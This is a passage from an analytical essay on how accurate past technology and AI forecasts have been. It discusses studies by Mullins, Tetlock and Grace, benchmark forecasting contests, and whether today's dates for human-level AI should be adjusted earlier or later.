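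Interim tests give forecasters feedback sooner. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in thirty years can also say what machines should be able to do in five. Bar-Hillel's collection of failed short-term forecasts was useful because it provided this kind of early feedback. But a test has to involve the difficult part of the problem, which DARPA's 1985 road-following test did not. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent machine.

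The record strongly supports wider ranges. I. J. Good's 1970 forecast had not come true even by the end of its range, and the RAND panel's forecast about IQ tests would still have been wrong if judged at the year by which such panels were typically 90% confident.

People underestimate delays even when they try to be pessimistic. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported an experiment in which students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56. Writing a thesis is mostly routine work, so forecasts that depend on insight should allow even more time for delays.

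A wide range, such as McCarthy's "five to 500 years", is hard to fault but less useful to someone who has to make a decision. A range with probabilities attached is better, because a planner can act on a 10% chance of something happening within seven years without knowing the most likely date.

Readers of forecasts can also guard against being impressed by a famous name. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and asking whether it would still be convincing. They offer no evidence that this works, but it takes little effort to try.

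The National Research Council argues that forecasting is valuable less for its accuracy than for reducing surprise. It recommends a permanent system that keeps old predictions, looks for early signs of change and revises its forecasts as new information arrives. It also wants more young researchers to take part, because forecasters usually ask established experts while younger people produce many of the innovations. The Council could not say how well this works because X2, a system that its sponsor had commissioned in 2007, had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis.

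Revising forecasts often would at least have helped with Go. In 1997 Hut could not have known about AlexNet, but anyone revising his forecast after 2012 had a reason to shorten it. Coulom's 2014 estimate was a tenth as long as Hut's, though still five times too long.

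## How the record compares with other technology forecasts and with later AI forecasts

A computer became chess champion 30 years later than Simon predicted, and one became Go champion about 80 years earlier than Hut predicted. People who forecast other technologies decades ahead also made large errors, so AI forecasters may have been typical. If forecasters since 2012 have kept the old habit of naming dates too soon, readers could correct today's dates by moving them later.

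### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. Albright later asked eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The scale ran from "Bingo" and "Okay" down to "What?", short for "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

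About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave the worst to human hibernation, missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. He attributed that field's accuracy to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967.

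But trends were visible in other fields too. Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who extended the historic pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and would have guessed too low only in electronics. Extending trends worked well for computers because that trend continued, which nobody could have known for certain in 1967.

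Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser was unsure whether they meant that so many would come true, but found some evidence in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have considered the forecasts on the main list more than 83% likely, but fewer than half came true.

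Futurists who grade their own forecasts report higher accuracy. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and says he found it sobering to reread Albright's result.

### Larger collections of forecasts

Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, built the largest collections of technology forecasts, first for the US Defense Department. They checked 310 forecasts in the first stage. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports that only two of nine attributes made a significant difference to accuracy: forecasts did better if they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the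 rest, though the data were not enough to explain why.

According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents in the larger second stage and could check 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts again did better than longer-term ones.

Most of this evidence is about technology, and much of it covers short horizons. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for a study of forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, on subjects including population and the economy. For that study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990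 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Among technology forecasts alone, 37% did. The table leaves out two methods with only 15 forecasts between them.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
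| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Mullins concluded that trend analysis beats expert opinion. But as the last column shows, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, the RAND study by Gordon and Helmer, which scored 11 out of 61 (18%) overall. Its panels may have done badly because they relied on expert opinion, or because brain implants and household robots are harder to forecast than the urban populations that the United Nations was projecting.

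She also concluded that every method beats a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. This does not follow from her test, which could only show that a method was significantly worse than guessing. Expert opinion succeeded less than 21% of the time, and there were too few forecasts to tell whether that was due to chance.

The success rate was about the same for horizons of 10 years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years. This is because the 30% rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error, 9 years for a 30-year forecast compared with 3 years for a 10-year forecast. The wider margin also explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier studies.

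Neither Mullins nor Fye et al. found a general tendency to predict events too early or too late. That would make the AI founders' errors, which all ran in one direction, very unusual, but lateness can be calculated only for events that have happened. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's analysis had a date of fulfilment, so her average leaves out predictions that are still unfulfilled. She had also removed 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. In the RAND study, the events that happened came on average six years sooner than the panels expected, but most of the panels' other predictions had not come true.

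Turing, Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky made twelve dated forecasts between 1950 and 1970, not counting the *Life* quotation and predictions too vague to score. Under the 30% rule, only Turing's forecast of computer memory succeeds. His forecast for the imitation game had to come true by 2015, ten years before the three-party experiments. One in twelve is much worse than 37%, but later writers remember these forecasts partly because they failed. Most of the forecasts were also about the same thing, a machine as intelligent as a person, which is much harder to build than most of the technologies in Mullins's sample.

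Other studies support the view that a success rate below one half is normal. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People were worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. For technology in general, Wise found that technical expertise made little difference to accuracy and expertise in the specific subject made none. The database of AI dates can no longer support the same claim about expertise in AI.

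The best results come from military forecasting. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020 and judged them quite accurate. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. This matches Albright's result, although forecasters in the 1990s could already see many of these systems in development.

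The errors differ in cause and direction. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that factories adopted the integrated systems of the 1980s more slowly than forecasters expected, and adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster. *Predicting the market evolution of computers* (Schnaars and Carvalho, 2004) concluded that the popular story that nobody saw the computer's potential was true only before 1950. Within a few years, some experts were expecting too much from computers, as the founders' forecasts show.

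### Are futurists any good?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research firm Arb to score the serious predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made about the real future. Arb judged a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's clear-cut predictions correct, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this record was fine. He was responding to people who dismiss all talk of the distant future on the grounds that past futurists did hopelessly badly, and the scores show that some of them did better than that.

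The software engineer Dan Luu also graded well-known futurists and came to a much harsher conclusion. He gave Ray Kurzweil a score of 7%. He found that most of the designer Jacque Fresco's predictions were too far in the future to judge, and that Fresco did very badly on the rest. Luu also examined the futurists' reasoning, and faulted Kurzweil for assuming that exponential progress must continue, interpreting data in his own favour, and picking up only superficial ideas about other fields.

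Karnofsky and Luu disagree less about the facts than they seem to. They mostly scored different people, so both could be right about the futurists they chose. They also had different standards in mind. A record can be good enough to show that long-range forecasting is possible and still be far too poor to plan by. Scores also depend heavily on who does the scoring. Luu gave Kurzweil 7%, while Armstrong's volunteers had given him 43% on his predictions for 2009 and 24% on those for 2019.

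Neither of them had a baseline, so their scores, like the volunteers' scores for Kurzweil, can't show whether these futurists did better than other well-informed people.

### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large studies of past forecasting accuracy to find out how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he reports that he found it difficult to learn much of value from any of them, including the one by Mullins, which he had commissioned.

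Vague wording is one reason forecasts are hard to check. A 1980 prediction that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. But a 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to sophisticated machines with a high IQ. Muehlhauser asks how many services count as many, and whether a chess program counts as a high-IQ machine. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. He found only rough figures for testing a prediction that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000.

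Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Words like "likely" don't help much, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

Muehlhauser would also like to compare forecasters with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same time, but such baselines rarely exist. He was not convinced by the random guess that Mullins used instead.

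Forecasters often had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check their answers. Because the studies, such as Mullins's comparison of trends with experts, were not experiments, they cannot show why one method did better than another.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults. He asked political experts precise questions with fixed answers, many of them about the next 5, 10 or 25 years. When he published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, although people often cite the study as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for horizons of up to 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting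 changes to borders. So expertise can help over decades on some questions, though neither of these topics resembles predicting an invention.

The record of other technologies is therefore only a rough guide, and readers can't use it to work out how many years to add to a new predicted date. It does suggest that forecasts often miss by decades, that computers are easier to forecast than most things, and that dates for human-level AI were less accurate than the average technology forecast.

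### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

AI forecasts made since 2012 are easier to score because many include probabilities. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened by then.

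Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later, and concluded that the experts had no consistent bias. His table shows slightly different totals, with six early, two on time and eight late, three of those by a year or less. The experts' best forecast was that AI would write high school history essays in 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right.

The errors look more systematic when the milestones are separated by date. The experts had expected nine of the 32 by the end of 2022. One, winning at poker, arrived on time, and the other eight were late. They had expected 21 after 2023, and six of those had already happened. This pattern reflects censoring, because by 2023 only early errors could be observed for the later milestones. The balance between early and late errors is therefore weak evidence about bias.

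The errors also differed by subject. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence observed in 2023 that progress had been slower than the 2016 experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. The experts thought a robot would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. Neither had happened by 2023. But they expected AI to start writing simple Python programs in 2026, and it was already doing so in 2021.

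Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the experts did much worse. Within a year, Alexander counted nine milestones that had come before their median dates and none that had come after. None could yet have been late, because the earliest median date was 2024. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine came before the date by which the experts had given them even a 10% chance. If the experts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would be expected to come that early.

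ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five of the milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Because all five surprises came from one product, they are not independent and are closer to one large error than to five. But the experts placed three other milestones several years in the future that had already been reached when they answered. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

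Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded rather than estimating a date. They would give an easy task about three years, a medium one five to ten, and a hard one fifty, whatever year they were asked. The median predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between the six years expected if everyone answered this way and the zero expected if everyone kept to their original dates. His explanation is a milder version of the complaint that AI is always twenty years away. It could also explain why the 2016 panel looked so accurate, because six or seven years happened to be about right for several tasks.

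AI then managed one of the hardest tasks much earlier than forecast. In the 2016 survey, the median date for AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, was 2051. In the 2022 survey it was 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The median date for proving new theorems good enough for top journals moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey.

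### Benchmarks and tournaments

Benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems, allow forecasts to be scored more strictly. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict progress on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, and MATH has problems from high school mathematics contests. Many of the contestants were "superforecasters", Tetlock's name for people with an excellent record on short-term questions.

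| Benchmark | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. According to Planned Obsolescence, he did much better the next time. In mid-2022 he gave probabilities for scores a year later, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, close to the middle. His improvement is consistent with research on expert judgement, which suggests that people can learn from quick feedback.

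A broader contest, for which Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, gave a more mixed result. It offered prizes for accuracy, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because the forecasters' underestimates of progress on benchmarks cancelled out their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

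Prieto suggests that AI may improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the rest of the world lag behind, though he has doubts about this. One of the computing measures covered the fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than AI. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after ChatGPT's release, when companies were spending far less on AI than they do now.

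The forecasts were also not very accurate. A score of zero means doing no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all similar questions on Metaculus. Prieto found no clear difference between forecasts of less than a year and forecasts of about two years, but these horizons are too short to show how accuracy changes over decades.

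In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought superforecasters and specialists together to discuss long-term risks and predict shorter-term events. When the institute scored the first results in 2025, both groups had underestimated AI on several benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. An AI earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the specialists had given it 8.6%.

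Both groups also thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 to 180 million. Stanford's AI Index estimated that Google had already spent $191 million worth of computing on Gemini Ultra, a model from December 2023. According to a comment below the Planned Obsolescence post, the specialists had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate. Sackman had warned in 1974 that social pressure can produce agreement in panels.

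The institute's panel of experts in 2026 had similar trouble, and AI systems overtook its median forecasts for some benchmarks.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters instead expected progress to be faster than it was. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. They later graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a step placed two years after publication would take just over three. This is a much smaller error than the founders made, but one year is a very short test. The scenario also speeds up dramatically later, so its early results are little evidence of whether the later steps will happen.

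People who expected rapid progress have had successes as well. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews admits that he was wrong to dismiss their concerns in 2015. He cites the analysts Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025, made at the end of 2024, were very accurate, except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on track for $650 to $700 billion.

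Matthews knows many of these people and works for the organisation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, and he picked his examples after seeing the results. He does mention the poor record of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists from the 1990s. His essay is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast because it sounds strange, but a fair test would need a list of forecasters drawn up in advance, including forgotten ones.

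The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tested his own predictions in this way. In January 2018 he published predictions about AI, driverless cars and space travel, with dates up to 2050. A year later he published *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), the first of 32 annual reviews he planned. He left the original predictions unedited, including the typing errors.

### Dates for human-level AI since 2016

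None of these results directly tests the forecast dates for human-level AI, most of which are still in the future. Alexander therefore looked at whether the forecasts were consistent with one another and over time.

In her 2016 survey, Grace asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, the median answer was 2138. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers are 77 years apart.

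On Metaculus, the forecast date for a fairly easy version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason and dropped again in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model. Some forecasters said this model confirmed that AI would keep improving with more computing power. One of the site's best forecasters thought the earlier forecasts had always been far from what AI progress suggested.

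A detailed model produced only slightly steadier forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, extended Moravec's method by estimating the computing power needed to train a machine like the human brain, as well as to run it, and how much companies would pay for that computing power. Her median date was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her.

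Nearly all changes in forecasts since then have been towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey median for machines better than humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. They argue that the evidence is stronger because surveys, prediction sites and models all moved in the same direction. That would be true if the methods were independent, but the forecasters read the same news and often one another's forecasts.

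### Should anyone correct today's dates?

One reason to move today's dates for human-level AI earlier is that most forecasters since 2021 have underestimated progress on tests of language and mathematics. Their dates for human-level AI have also kept moving earlier, which suggests they may not be using all the information they have. If they were, their next revision would be as likely to be later as earlier. A forecaster who is confident that the median will be earlier next year has a reason to give an earlier date now.

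The older record supports a case for moving AI forecast dates later. The field's founders predicted dates that were decades too early, and Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 innovations, but only about 45 occurred. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than actually occurred in its first year.

The size and direction of the correction depend almost entirely on which past forecast one picks. The median forecast in Grace's 2023 survey was 2047, a wait of 24 years. Turing's imitation game took 1.5 times as long as he predicted, and the same factor would extend the wait to 36 years and move the date to 2059. The 2016 experts expected to wait 35 years for an AI that could match the best Putnam competitors, but it took nine. That ratio would shorten the wait to about six years and move the date to 2029.

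Alexander opposes all such corrections. Forecasters already know about hype and excessive caution, and many try to allow for both, so a reader who adds or subtracts years is replacing their judgement with a quick guess. He notes that each side of the debate sees bias only in the other. He prefers to accept the combined forecasts of 2023, which put a machine that could do anything a person can 10 to 40 years away, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

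His argument is convincing for large corrections, but less convincing when it claims that a reader can never improve on the experts. In 2022 the experts failed to notice milestones that AI had already reached, and anyone who had followed the news could have corrected those answers.

The benchmark results justify adjusting forecasts of scores on language and mathematics tests upward for 2021 to 2025. This pattern may not last, since Steinhardt's second set of forecasts needed no correction. The adjustment also does not carry over to dates for human-level AI. Benchmark forecasters know the test and its latest score, and find out within a year or two who was right, while people forecasting human-level AI have to guess which abilities are still missing, including physical ones, where the 2016 experts expected too much progress.

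If human-level AI means high scores on intellectual tests, the recent errors are some reason to lean towards earlier dates. If it means machines that do most people's jobs, Prieto's results give no such reason, because the forecasters in his tournament did not underestimate AI's economic effects.
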